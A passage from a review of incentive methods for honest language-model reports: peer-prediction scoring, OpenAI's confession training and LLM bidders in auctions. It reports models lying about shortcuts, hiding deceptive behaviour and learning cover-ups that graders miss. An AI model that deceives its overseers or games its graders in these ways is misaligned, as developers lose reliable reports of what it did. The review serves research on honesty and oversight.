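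Chen and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret approaches zero. This isn't enough to ensure honesty, as the constructed no-regret graders showed. The stronger claim that reports converge to truthful ones depends on keeping each policy close to a truthful reference. The method never changes the language models' weights, so it can't show where gradient training on this score would lead.

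*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the models' weights. Several models answer a question one after another, and the final answer, which combines the others, becomes the training target. Pointwise mutual information, which Qiu and colleagues' score also uses, measures how informative each response is about that target. Using different models makes it less likely that they all drift into the same empty answer by accident. But the target still comes from the group, so a mistake that most of the models share would enter the training signal.

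### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early proof-of-concept method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut, without depending on peers. According to the paper behind it, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), reinforcement learning can inadvertently give models an incentive to lie about what they did. After answering, the model therefore writes a separate confession that assesses whether the answer followed its instructions.

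The reward for the confession is kept separate from the reward for the answer, which is meant to make honesty the easiest option. Suppose a model has taken a shortcut, and a grader would detect a false confession 30% of the time. If a confession earns 1 unless the grader catches a lie, in which case it earns 0, an honest confession earns 1 and a cover-up earns 0.7 on average. If admitting the shortcut also reduced the reward for the answer by 0.5, honesty would earn a net 0.5, less than the cover-up's 0.7, and training would favour the cover-up.

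This resembles the second-price auction, where a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays. The confession does not affect what the model earns for its answer, so the model has no reason to distort it. The rule also does not change the incentive to take shortcuts. A model could keep breaking instructions and confess every time, and its confessions would still be useful to a developer who wants to know about the violations.

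According to one summary of *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, in this way, and it revealed deceptive behaviour that it otherwise hid in its answers. This is better evidence about rewards for honesty in a frontier model than the peer-prediction work offers, but the incentive in the example exists only because the grader catches some lies. If the model learns cover-ups that the grader always misses, the incentive disappears in those cases, as the GRPO runs with lie detectors showed. The grader must also penalise false admissions, or the best policy would be to confess to everything.

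### Language models as bidders

Training starts from a model's existing behavior, which can determine the outcome when the training uses policy gradient. This behavior is easy to measure in auctions because the honest bid is known exactly.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tests five language models, none of them trained for the task, in seven auction settings taken from published experiments with people. The main comparisons use GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are several generations old and didn't reason at length before bidding. In second-price auctions, most of the models that departed from honest bidding bid below their values, whereas people tend to bid above theirs.

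The models did have difficulty with the same auction formats as people. Their bids were further from the theoretical optimum in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. Where the data were adequate, bids came closer to it in ascending clock auctions, where the price rises in steps and bidders decide whether to stay in. A bidder who stays in until the price reaches its value gets the same result as from an honest sealed bid, but only has to compare the current price with that value. A sealed bid requires it to think through what rivals might do.

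The payoffs are essentially the same in both formats, so a participant that worked out best responses would behave the same way in both. But according to *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, framing the auction as a clock was enough to improve the bids of two of the three main models. Untrained models evidently respond to how the rules are described as well as to the payoffs.

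*Engineering Simplicity* (September 2026) tests this sensitivity. Three language models bid against each other in second-price and clock auctions, with values drawn uniformly from 0 to 49. The study also varies the instructions, for example by telling the bidder to consider the worst case for each bid, or by restating the second-price rule as a "price to win" that the other bids determine.

Better instructions could matter more than further training in an auction like this, because the incentive to correct a small underbid is weak. If both rivals bid their true values, a bidder with value 30 makes an average profit of about 3.8 by bidding 30 and about 3.5 by bidding 25. The underbid changes the result in only about 11% of auctions, so a model that learns from its own profits would need many auctions to learn that bidding 30 is better. Against a rival that always bid 40, it would never learn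 this, like the losing bidders with fixed values described earlier.
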